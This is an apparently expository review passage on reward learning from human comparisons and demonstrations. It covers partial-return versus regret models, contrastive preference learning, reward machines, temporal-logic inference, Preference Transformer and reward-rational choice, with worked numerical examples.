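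Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) express this difficulty algebraically in *Contrastive Preference Learning*. Their argument concerns policies, but it also applies to rewards. Each comparison is written as a row of numbers with one entry for every possible state-action pair. Ignoring discounting, the entry is 1 if the pair occurs in the preferred clip, −1 if it occurs in the rejected clip and 0 if it occurs in neither. An answer gives evidence only about the difference between the two clips' total rewards. There are normally far more pairs than answers, so many reward functions explain the answers equally well. A neural network narrows the choice by giving similar scores to steps that look similar, which lets an answer about one clip inform the scoring of others.

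Comparisons can't show which of two events deserves the reward if the events always occur together, just as speed couldn't be separated from road width for the driver whose fast roads were all wide. This is sometimes useful, because if the approach to a good event appears with it in most preferred clips, the approach gets some reward too, and the agent is rewarded before it reaches the event.

### The results of 2017

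*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* reports results on eight simulated robot tasks, seven Atari games and a few behaviours that had no existing reward function. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers tentatively attribute this to the effect just described, in which the learned reward gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward. Human labels worked better than synthetic ones on the task with a four-legged robot called Ant. People had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright, and this turned out to be a better hint than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

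The Atari games needed 5,500 human comparisons each, and results varied:

| Game | Result |
| --- | --- |
| *BeamRider*, *Pong* | Synthetic labels matched or came close to training on the true score with 3,300 comparisons |
| *Seaquest*, *Qbert* | Synthetic labels got near that level eventually, but more slowly; with human answers the *Qbert* agent never beat the first level |
| *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* | Synthetic labels brought large improvements but never matched training on the true score |
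| *Enduro* | Human answers beat training on the true score with the same learning algorithm |

On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40 per cent smaller. The researchers suspected that the shortfall came from mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and bursts of labelling that covered too narrow a part of the game.

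In *Enduro*, the agent scores by passing other cars, which it rarely manages through random exploration. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could learn before it first passed one. In *Qbert*, however, the researchers suspected that short clips were too confusing to judge.

For the new behaviours, the researchers answered the queries themselves. The simulated one-legged robot learned its backflips from 900 comparisons, and a two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800, each in less than an hour. With about 1,300 comparisons, an *Enduro* agent learned to drive level with other cars for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it. There is no score to compare these results against, and the judges were experts, but the method was intended for cases like these.

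The researchers estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. Reducing the number of answers much further would therefore have saved little money.

### Why the questions have to continue

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In *Pong*, an agent could learn to avoid losing points without learning to win them. It then played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

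A reward model fitted to clips of an untrained agent's poor play captures only part of the true reward. A beginner at *Pong* misses many balls and rarely wins a point on purpose, so the early clips probably contain much more evidence about missing balls than about winning points. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no clip has covered, where the model's predictions are guesses. Training worsens this because it pushes the agent towards whatever the model scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

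Fresh comparisons correct these mistakes because the new clips show what the agent has just learned to do. DAgger does the same with demonstrations. In Atari games, the researchers began with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent, then roughly halved the rate of new comparisons as the agent's playing time doubled. The judge therefore has to be available throughout training.

### How long should a clip be?

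The researchers also trained the simulated robots on comparisons of single frames. These robots performed much worse, and matching the results from clips would have taken many more comparisons. A longer clip was considerably more helpful than a shorter one, but considerably less helpful per frame.

The researchers chose clips of one to two seconds based on how long people took to judge them. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so shortening the clip further saved almost no time. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this proportional growth had begun. Compared with Akrour and colleagues, who asked about whole trajectories, they collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

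This rule for choosing a clip length does not account for when the quality of a behaviour becomes visible. A fall or a flip is over in a second or two, so a short clip can show all of it. If a choice shows its effect only a minute later, a short clip cannot include both, and the choice looks neutral by itself.

Even so, short clips can be enough for some delayed rewards. If a clip shows a chest opening, the reward model can learn to reward opening chests. Reinforcement learning then has to find the long route to the chest, because it adds up predicted rewards over the whole trajectory, not just the clip. But such a clip exists only if the agent sometimes opens a chest. Until then, synthetic labels help little, since a program that adds up the true reward scores both clips at zero and labels them a tie. Ties never made up a large majority of the answers in the 2017 Atari experiments, but they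 could in a game with a much rarer reward.

Longer clips would show more of the behaviour but take longer to judge. If judging time kept growing in proportion to clip length, a pair of one-minute clips would take two to three minutes to judge instead of three to five seconds, and 700 comparisons would take 23 to 39 hours instead of less than one. This extrapolates far beyond the lengths the researchers tested, but a person cannot watch two minutes of video in much less than two minutes without skipping parts or speeding it up. In the robot tasks, each answer would also cover 600 to 2,400 steps per clip, making it harder to tell which step mattered.

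People judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, a finding called the peak-end rule. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026), a study of how game players label their own emotions, relies on this rule. If raters judge a robot's long trajectory in the same way, a plain sum of rewards will not describe their answers well.

A person can also watch a short clip and judge what it is likely to lead to, as the *Enduro* contractors did. Short clips can therefore help teach long behaviour, but the Bradley-Terry formula over summed rewards assumes that people don't judge clips this way.

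### Reward so far, or distance from the best

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two accounts of what people judge when they compare clips. The usual account is that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. The alternative is that they compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

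Write V*(s) for the best return an agent could still obtain from state s. When actions have predictable effects, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)).

A clip's regret is zero if every action in the clip was optimal, and positive otherwise. The chance of preferring a clip then follows the same logistic formula as before, but with the negative of the regret in place of the summed reward.

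Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each start 5 steps from the goal and last 3 steps. In one clip the agent walks towards the goal, and in the other it walks away.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps from the goal at the end | 2 | 8 |
| Sum of rewards in the clip | −3 | −3 |
| Best return still available, V*(end) | −2 | −8 |
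| Regret | −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0 | −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−6)), or 99.8 per cent. Most people would readily agree that the second prediction is closer to what people would choose.

Knox and colleagues give a starker example with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. One clip ends as the car is heading towards the wall, before it hits. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return, because the scrape lowers the reward and the crash has not happened yet. The second clip is better when judged by regret, if escaping with a scrape was the best the car could do.

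When outcomes depend partly on luck, Knox and colleagues define regret by the decisions made. They sum V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in state s. Buying a losing lottery ticket therefore has the same regret as buying a winning one, although their partial returns are very different.

If people judge clips by regret, their preferences can reflect consequences that come after a short clip ends, but only because the judge anticipates them. To see that a move was good, a person needs some idea of how the rest of the task would go if played well. That is easy on a map with a marked goal, but in a long and unfamiliar task the judge may not know. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the regret assumption is less reliable where people have less expertise.

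### What people did

To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. Coins and roadblocks changed the score slightly. People knew the rewards and could easily recognise bad driving, but would have found it hard to work out the best route from most cells. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

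Regret predicted those preferences slightly better than partial return did. Its cross-entropy loss was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that people's actual answers were given a typical probability of about 57, 54 and 50 per cent. Both models left much of what people chose unpredicted. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that improved the vehicle's prospects more, which the partial return model cannot explain.

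The gap was clearer in the driving learned from few preferences. When the researchers divided the preferences into training sets of about 18 to 90, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected part of the data specifically to improve the partial return model's results, and without that part it did worse than random driving.

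One reason is that comparing equal-length clips cannot determine the zero point of a reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises both clips' partial returns equally, so the predicted preferences do not change, but the best behaviour can. If each step has a reward of -1, the agent should reach the goal quickly. Adding 2 makes each reward +1, and the agent should then stay away from the goal for as long as possible. Regret does not have this problem, because changing which actions are best also changes the regrets. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret are always enough to identify the optimal policies, while answers based on partial return sometimes are not.

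The 2017 experiments largely avoided the problem by hiding the ends of games from the agents and replacing early endings in the robot tasks with a penalty. The researchers did this so that endings would not reveal information about the task, but it also prevented agents from gaining by finishing sooner or later. A robot that has to complete a delivery and stop could still gain this way.

### Mistaking one for the other

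*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why methods based on partial return have worked so well if people judge by regret. The partial-return and regret accounts both add up a score over the steps of a clip and apply the same logistic formula. If the answers reflect regret, the fitted score is an estimate of the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), even if the researcher calls it a reward.

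In the worked example, the advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still learns the best policy, since the best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less. It also learns faster than from the true reward, because each step's score shows immediately whether the step was a mistake. The agent has less to learn about the late consequences of its actions because the judge has already considered them. Adversarial IRL, which learns from demonstrations, also arrives at the advantage when training succeeds completely, and that advantage is just as tied to the environment it came from.

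Problems arise when the estimate is slightly wrong. Suppose the learned scores are all 1.5 too high, which would not change any predicted preference between equal-length clips. A step towards the goal now earns 1.5 and a step away earns -0.5. Pacing back and forth earns 1 per round trip, so an undiscounted agent does best by pacing forever and never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues compared treating the learned scores as rewards with simply taking the highest-scoring action in each state, over 1,080 runs in small grid worlds. The two approaches performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers correctly predicted which approach would do better, based on whether the task should end and whether some loop earned a positive total.

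Adding imaginary zero-reward steps after the end of the task helps to anchor the scores, but it did not eliminate the problem. The researchers warn that a learned reward can still arbitrarily bias an agent towards or against finishing.

Neither account captures the order of events, because both add up scores that each depend only on the current state and action. Reward models with memory can capture that order.

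### Learning the policy without a reward

Regret is awkward to use for learning a reward because V* depends on the reward function. Each time training changes the reward, the optimal policy has to be worked out again. Knox and colleagues approximated V* in their grid worlds by taking the best result from a fixed set of policies. Hejna and colleagues considered such methods too brittle for complex tasks and developed one that doesn't use a reward function.

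Their method, contrastive preference learning, relies on a fact about maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to earn reward while keeping its choices as varied as possible. The best policy π* and its advantage A* are then two forms of the same information:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s),

where α sets how much the agent values variety. Substituting this into the regret model gives a prediction that mentions only the policy. Ignoring discounting, the chance that a person prefers the first clip is

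P₁ = logistic(α × (the sum of log π(a | s) over clip 1 − the sum of log π(a | s) over clip 2)).

Training adjusts π directly until it predicts people's answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. In the goal example, suppose that α = 1 and that a policy takes each step towards the goal with probability 0.8 and each step away with probability 0.1. The first clip is then 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times as probable as the second under the policy, so P₁ is 512/513, or 99.8 per cent. The method resembles behaviour cloning of the preferred clips, but it also pushes the policy away from the actions in the rejected ones.

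The shift problem disappears because the probabilities in each state must add up to one, but the ambiguity about which steps mattered remains. With a limited number of answers, a policy can predict them all and still favour actions that appear in no clip. Hejna and colleagues address this by giving the rejected clip less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

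Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 64-step clips taken from policies that succeeded about half the time. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, it did better in five of the six tasks than a method that first learns a reward. With camera images as input, the two methods performed about equally. Contrastive preference learning trained 1.6 times as fast and needed less than a quarter as many parameters. More comparisons per clip improved its results in all tasks but one, as expected from the argument about overlap, though the reward-based method benefited less and sometimes got worse.

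These answers came from a program that judged by estimated regret, as contrastive preference learning assumes people do. Hejna and colleagues argue that such answers should also suit the reward-based method, since an advantage is an easy reward to learn from. Their results with real human answers were mixed. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 preferences, so they first trained a model to imitate the person's choices between clips and used it to label many more pairs. On one dataset for a one-legged robot, contrastive preference learning scored 109, against 89 and 87 for two methods that learn a reward. On one for a walking robot, it scored 48, against 72 and 77. The researchers suspect that the person who labelled the second dataset followed rules planned in advance instead of judging by regret.

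Training on longer clips would require more memory with this method too. As tested, the method also learned entirely from recordings, so the agent did not experience its own mistakes during training. Comparisons do, however, provide some information about bad behaviour that expert demonstrations would not. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adopts the method's regret-based loss and cites the criticism of partial return as its reason for avoiding a separate reward model.

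### Changing how people answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the mismatch by getting people to answer according to a chosen formula, rather than by looking for a formula that fits people. They again used the delivery game.

Showing people the partial return or the regret of each clip moved their answers towards that measure. This isn't possible in practice, because computing these numbers requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. Training people to calculate one of the measures also moved their answers towards it within the same game. Training in regret improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return made them worse. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial returns, so bringing people's answers closer to a model's does not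 help if the model's answers contain too little information.

Training worked less reliably in a second game, which had a spaceship and different rewards. People trained to use partial return kept using it, but people trained to use regret showed no measurable shift towards it. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. Regret training also had less room to improve answers, since untrained people's answers already fitted regret better than trained people's answers fitted partial return.

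Changing the question takes much less effort. Some participants were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and others "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first wording shifted answers towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount, while the second shifted them towards regret by an amount that could have been chance. Both led to near-optimal learned behaviour more often than the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" The experiments were small, with nine people per group, and in a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, one wording shifted answers towards a measure it was not meant to encourage.

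Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting both judgments based on partial return and judgments based on regret. The first kind can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and the second that buying the ticket was a mistake. For a long task, this would mean asking separately whether a clip shows a good result and whether it shows a good decision.

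## Tasks in which the order of events matters

The key-and-chest task is small enough to show exactly how both methods fail when order matters. The agent starts in the hall, between the key and the chest, so in four moves it leaves the hall twice. It can visit the key twice, the chest twice, the key and then the chest (route A), or the chest and then the key (route B). Only route A earns the point.

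A reward model whose only inputs are the current cell and move gives routes A and B the same return, since they contain the same four moves in a different order. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that people will choose each route 50 per cent of the time. If 1,000 people compare the routes and all choose A, the prediction is still 50 per cent. Each answer raises the reward for each of the four moves because it appears in route A and lowers it by the same amount because it appears in route B, so training leaves the rewards unchanged.

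IRL does no better. A demonstrator who always follows route A visits the key once and the chest once, and moves left once and right once from the hall. Maximum-entropy IRL starts with all weights at zero, which gives each of the four routes a probability of one quarter. The average counts over the four routes are the same as the demonstrator's, so the gradient, which is the difference between them, is zero. The weights therefore stay at zero however many demonstrations are added, and all four routes keep the same reward.

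In a larger world the weights would change, because someone who walks straight to a key and then to a chest visits different cells from someone who wanders. But a reward defined on cells can only reward being in particular places, so the learner in *Data for IRL* rewarded the path and did not learn the link between the key and the chest.

### Adding one remembered fact

The simplest reward that depends on whether the agent holds the key has one feature, the number of times the agent reaches the chest with the key in hand. This feature is 1 on route A and 0 on the other three. If its weight is w, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is exp(w) / (exp(w) + 1). When 95 people in 100 choose A, training gives w ≈ 2.9, which predicts 95 per cent.

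The same feature fixes the problem in IRL. The demonstrator's feature total is 1 and the model's average is initially ¼, so the gradient is 0.75 and the feature's weight rises. If the demonstrator takes route A nine times in ten, the weight stops rising at about 3.3, where the model also gives route A a probability of 0.9.

A learner rarely starts with exactly the right feature. If it has a separate reward for every combination of cell and key, it can explain a preference for A over B in several ways. The agent carries the key for longer on route A, so one explanation is that carrying the key is good in itself. Comparing route A with the route that visits the key twice would test this explanation, because the agent holds the key equally long on both.

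The policy also needs the remembered fact. An agent that sees only its current cell must use the same action probabilities each time it stands in the hall. If it goes left with probability p, it follows route A with probability p(1 − p), which is at most one quarter. It therefore cannot open the chest more often than that, even with a perfect reward function.

### Writing the order down

The fact to remember is obvious in a task with three cells. For bigger tasks, researchers use two compact ways to write down what to remember, and a learner can search for a description in either form.

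A reward machine is a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. It has a handful of nodes and starts in one of them. Each event moves it to a node, possibly the same one, and pays a reward. The key-and-chest task needs two nodes:

| Current node | Agent enters the key cell | Agent enters the hall | Agent enters the chest cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No key | Go to "has key", 0 points | Stay, 0 points | Stay, 0 points |
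| Has key | Stay, 0 points | Stay, 0 points | Stay, 1 point |

The current node holds the one fact that the agent has to remember.

A temporal-logic formula is a statement about a whole trajectory that is either true or false. Linear temporal logic, which Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the usual "and", "or" and "not". "(Not chest) until key, and eventually chest" is true of route A and false of route B. It is also false of a trajectory in which the agent tries the chest, goes back for the key and then opens the chest, although the reward machine would reward that trajectory. "Eventually (key, and from then on eventually chest)" is true of that trajectory.

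### Recovering the order from demonstrations

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) infers a formula of this kind. The method starts from a list of possible subtasks and a program that detects when each one is complete. The candidate formulas are made of three sorts of condition: something always holds, the agent eventually completes a subtask, or one subtask comes before another. The method then uses the demonstrations to calculate a probability for each formula.

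That calculation requires the probability of a demonstration under each formula, which depends on how the demonstrator behaves. Shah and colleagues replace this probability with a simple rule. If a demonstration satisfies a formula, each condition in the formula doubles the likelihood; otherwise, the likelihood is close to zero. They reason that a trajectory is unlikely to meet many conditions by accident.

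Suppose someone lays a table by putting down a plate, then a fork, then a glass. A formula that requires this order contains three ordering conditions (plate before fork, plate before glass, fork before glass), so its likelihood is 2³ = 8 times that of the same formula without them. After three identical demonstrations the ratio is 512. One demonstration with the fork first almost rules out the strict formula. The method therefore infers that an order is required if it appears in every demonstration, unless the prior probabilities favour looser formulas strongly enough.

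The inferred formulas were more than 90 per cent similar to the true ones on an artificial task and on real table setting. The researchers also applied the method to air-combat exercises with many aircraft, using examples of both failure and success, and its results agreed well with the judgements of an expert acting as mission commander.

Shah and colleagues tell the learner in advance what counts as an event. In *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) present a method that learns both what counts as an event and the logical structure of the temporal logic formula. They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while trying, imperfectly, to keep some cost low. They tested the method on simulated tasks for a seven-joint robot arm and a quadrotor drone.

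Reward machines call for a different approach, because the learner sees neither the rewards nor the current node. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer the nodes from changes in the demonstrator's behaviour:

1. For each location and each history of events, the learner records the probabilities with which the demonstrator chooses each action.
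2. It collects pairs of histories after which the demonstrator acts differently in the same location. In the key-and-chest task, the demonstrator tends to go left from the hall at the start but right after visiting the key. These two histories must lead to different nodes, since nothing else could explain the change.
3. A SAT solver, which is a program that looks for true-or-false assignments meeting a list of constraints, searches for a machine that keeps all these pairs apart. It tries one node, then two, and so on until it finds one.
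4. Ordinary IRL finds the rewards, treating each combination of location and node as a state.

The method provably recovers a machine that produces the same behaviour as the true one when given the demonstrator's policy for histories up to a certain length. That length is the number of locations times the square of the largest number of nodes allowed. In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 16-cell grid, a task with a four-node machine. The guarantee requires histories of up to 16 × 4² = 256 steps, but 7,264 pairs of histories of up to six steps were enough to recover the machine exactly. In another layout with a hallway between the rooms, the researchers used nine steps and 241,435 pairs, because reaching every node takes longer histories.

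These figures do not show how many demonstrations are needed, because the learner is given the demonstrator's exact action probabilities after every possible history, including histories in which things have gone wrong. Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a finite set of recordings to future work. That problem is likely to be much harder. With few recordings, two histories can appear to lead to different behaviour by chance, and a single pair wrongly judged to differ can force an extra node into the machine.

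### Reward models with a memory

A neural network can build its own memory without a list of events or a fixed set of nodes. Early and colleagues used a recurrent network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a list of numbers from step to step and updates it with each new observation. They limited that list to two numbers, which was enough for each of their tasks. The tasks included fetching a key, waiting until a treasure became valuable, following a moving treasure, and charging up before collecting. In the hardest task, a simulated spacecraft had to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

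Their training labels were total returns for whole trajectories, supplied by a program with access to the true reward, rather than comparisons. The network learned per-step rewards that added up to each total. A label on a whole trajectory always covers both the key and the chest, but people would find an exact number much harder to supply than a preference. The researchers then passed the network's memory to the agent along with the reward, so the policy could also use information about earlier events. Agents trained this way matched, and sometimes beat, agents with access to the true reward and the true hidden state.

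Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learned from comparisons made by people. They kept the logistic formula but replaced the sum of rewards over a clip with a weighted sum,

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

where H is the length of the clip. Each reward r_t depends on everything in the clip up to step t, so reaching a chest can score differently after a key. Each weight w_t depends on the whole clip, so one striking moment can count for more than the rest. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the usual model again. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, computes both.

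The researchers answered between 100 and 1,000 queries for each dataset. They then trained agents from existing recordings, using one of three reward models or the benchmark's true reward. Each row below shows scores averaged over four datasets. The first two rows use a scale on which an expert scores 100, and the last gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
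| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking robots | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm lifting and moving objects | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Adding memory did not always help, as the LSTM did worse than the memoryless model on the robot arm and scored zero on one large maze. The true rewards in these benchmarks also ignore history, so the transformer's lead does not prove that it learned about order. Kim and colleagues suggest that past steps help the transformer produce a more useful reward even when the labels come from a history-free program. People's answers also often differed from the program's. In the maze, for example, people considered the direction the robot was heading, which the program did not factor in.

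A double backflip is a better test because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned in the air. With 300 human queries, a one-legged robot learned double backflips using the reward from Preference Transformer, but not using the reward from the memoryless model.

While the agent trains, the transformer reward model receives only the most recent H steps, the length of one clip. Anything earlier is lost unless the current state still shows it. If a clip lasts two seconds and the agent found the key a minute ago, the model's input doesn't show that the chest should now open. Longer clips would help but would take longer to judge. The benchmark policies also chose their actions from the current state alone, so on a task like the three-cell one, the one-quarter limit would apply however good the reward was.

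### Composing the sequences to compare

A learner can also write its own sequences of events and ask which is better, without waiting for an agent to act them out. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses such questions to learn reward machines. Its algorithm, REMAP, adapts L*, a classic method for learning automata in which the learner asks for the value of one sequence at a time.

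REMAP keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each possible continuation. The values of the entries are unknown, so REMAP sorts them using a teacher's judgements of which of two sequences is better or whether they are equal. Two histories belong to the same node if no continuation gives them different results. In the key-and-chest task, the teacher would prefer "key, chest" to "chest". Adding "chest" to "key" and to an empty history gives different results, so the two histories need different nodes. The teacher compares the reward due at the end of each sequence, which differs slightly from the usual comparison of total reward.

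Once the table is consistent, a solver fills in reward values that fit the answers, and REMAP proposes a complete machine. The teacher either accepts it or returns a sequence that the machine gets wrong, along with the correct value. If the teacher never makes a mistake, REMAP always finds the smallest correct machine. It proposes at most n + k − 1 machines, where n is the number of nodes and k the number of possible reward values, so a ten-node machine with two reward values takes at most 11 proposals.

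In tests on 14 tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail or collecting materials to build a tool, the number of comparisons closely followed 0.21 × N × ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons. L* would need 1,000 questions, but each answer would have to be an exact value.

The teacher in these tests was a program that gave perfectly consistent answers. A person might manage the comparisons, but could hardly inspect a proposed machine for errors. Hsiung and colleagues also tried a weaker check in which the teacher tested each proposed machine on randomly chosen sequences. As the number of test sequences rose, the chance of recovering the exact machine approached 1. Hsiung and colleagues left inconsistent answers for future work. Such answers matter because one wrong answer can split a node in two.

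### An automaton as the judge

In *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from automaton feedback, no person answers anything. An engineer writes the required order as an automaton, and a program uses it to compare the agent's trajectories. The basic score is

score(τ) = w_s × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w_d × (distance to the next subgoal),

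with w_s much larger than w_d. An agent that has the key and is far from the chest therefore beats one that is standing next to the key without having picked it up. The scores serve only to decide which trajectory wins. A second version adds up values for the automaton's transitions, which the researchers take from an agent trained on a simpler task with the same structure.

The reward model receives the automaton's current state along with the agent's own, so it does not have to learn which past events to track. Its loss for each pair of trajectories is max(0, m − (R̂₁ − R̂₂)), where R̂₁ and R̂₂ are the predicted returns of the winner and the loser and m is a margin. With m = 1, a pair adds 0.6 to the loss if the winner's predicted return is 0.4 higher, and nothing if it is higher by 1 or more. The static variant learns the reward once from random trajectories, while the dynamic variant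 keeps updating it as the policy improves.

Alinejad and colleagues tested six tasks. Four were grid worlds of 25 to 64 cells, including a dungeon in which the agent needs a key to open a chest containing a sword, and needs both the sword and a shield to defeat a dragon. In the other two tasks, a car collects items in hilly terrain and a warehouse robot carries out a five-step routine. The baselines included a hand-written reward, a reward machine and a method based on temporal logic. Measured by reward per training step, the dynamic variant did best in two of the grid worlds, and both variants were competitive in the other two. Both variants outperformed all the baselines on the car and warehouse tasks. The researchers do not report how many preference comparisons they used.

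They also checked the scores in the dungeon. Over 200 trajectories, a score combining both versions had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward earned and 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed. The second correlation is partly built in because the score includes completed subgoals. For a better check, they scored 200 unfinished trajectories using the transition values alone, then ran the agent 50 times from the end of each. The agent finished the task in 94 per cent of runs from the higher-scoring half of the trajectories and 73 per cent from the lower-scoring half.

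A theorem guarantees that the learned policy comes within a small error of the best possible one. It assumes a finite task, preferences that match the true objective, a reward model able to represent them, and unlimited practice in every situation. It also assumes that learned returns are close to the true ones on most trajectories. The guarantee depends heavily on this last assumption, and more comparisons would not ensure that it holds, because a ranking loss can rank trajectories correctly without getting the size of the differences in their returns right.

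*RLAF* is therefore evidence that comparisons can turn a known order of events into a reward that is easy to learn from. It does not test whether the order itself can be learned from comparisons, because the automaton already specifies it.

### Telling a required order from a habit

In another of the *RLAF* grid worlds, the agent builds a bridge from wood and iron, which it may collect in either order. A demonstrator who fetches the wood first shows that this order works, but not whether it is necessary. Under Shah and colleagues' rule, each such demonstration doubles the likelihood of a formula that requires wood first, relative to one that allows either order.

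If demonstrators chose the order at random, five recordings would all show the same order only about 6 per cent of the time, so the false rule would usually disappear quickly. But people have habits, and ten recordings from someone who always starts with the wood provide little more evidence about order than one.

Researchers can test directly whether order matters by asking someone to compare two attempts that differ only in the order of wood and iron. A tie suggests that either order will do, and a clear preference suggests that the order matters, though perhaps only as a matter of taste. Ten subtasks have 10! ≈ 3.6 million possible orders but only 45 pairs, so 45 well-chosen questions could cover every pair if the answers were reliable and the pairs did not interact.

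It is hard to put the right pair of clips in front of a judge, because in the usual training loop the clips come from the agent's own attempts. If an agent moved at random in the three-cell world, one pair of clips in eight would compare route A with route B. But if a task has five subtasks in a strict order, an agent that completed all five in a random order would get the order right once in 120 attempts, and an untrained agent would seldom complete all five. Each clip also has to be long enough to include both relevant events. REMAP avoids these problems by composing its own sequences, but a person would then have to judge a list of events instead of a video, and a program would have to detect those events reliably.

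Comparisons can also reveal differences that never appear in a demonstrator's behaviour. In another test by Shehab and colleagues, a robot had to stack blocks in one arrangement and then a second, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. After either success or failure, nothing the robot did could change its reward, so the demonstrator moved at random in both cases. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted this behaviour. An attempt that went through the forbidden arrangement could end in the same place as one that avoided it, and be followed by the same actions, but a person comparing the two attempts would know which was better.

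## How much a demonstration and a comparison tell the learner

A demonstration and a comparison are both choices, so a learner can interpret them with the same formula. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model each piece of human feedback as a pick from a set of options C. The chance of picking option c is

P(c | R, C) = exp(β R(c)) / (the sum of exp(β R(c′)) over all options c′ in C),

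where R(c) is the return of option c under a candidate reward R, and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and with a very large β they almost always choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula with a person who settles for "good enough". If all the learner knows is that the person's choices fall short of the best by some average amount, this distribution assumes the least beyond that. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

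This is the Bradley-Terry model when C contains two trajectories, and the maximum-entropy IRL model when C contains every trajectory the demonstrator could have produced. In both cases, the learner multiplies each candidate reward's prior probability by the probability of the person's choice under that reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. It can process a mix of demonstrations and comparisons one item at a time.

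### One choice, worked through

Suppose there are three routes and two candidate rewards, P and Q, which the learner considers equally likely.

| | Return of route 1 | Return of route 2 | Return of route 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward P | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward Q | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With β = 1, a demonstrator takes route 1 with probability e² / (e² + e + 1) = 0.67 under P and e² / (e² + e² + 1) = 0.47 under Q. A demonstration of route 1 therefore raises the probability of P from 50 to 59 per cent.

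A judge's preference for route 1 over route 2 has a probability of 0.73 under reward P and 0.50 under reward Q, so observing it also raises the probability of P from 50 to 59 per cent. A preference for route 1 over route 3 has a probability of 0.88 under both rewards, so the probability of P stays at 50 per cent.

Route 1 has the same return under P and Q, so the evidence in the demonstration comes entirely from the demonstrator not choosing route 2. If Q were true, the demonstrator would have been just as likely to choose it. The first comparison tests route 2 directly and provides the same evidence from two options. The second uses a pair on which P and Q agree, so the answer doesn't help the learner distinguish between them.

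A more reliable person tells the learner only a little more. With β = 5, the demonstration and the useful comparison each raise the probability of P to only 67 per cent, because even a careful person would pick route 1 half the time if Q were true.

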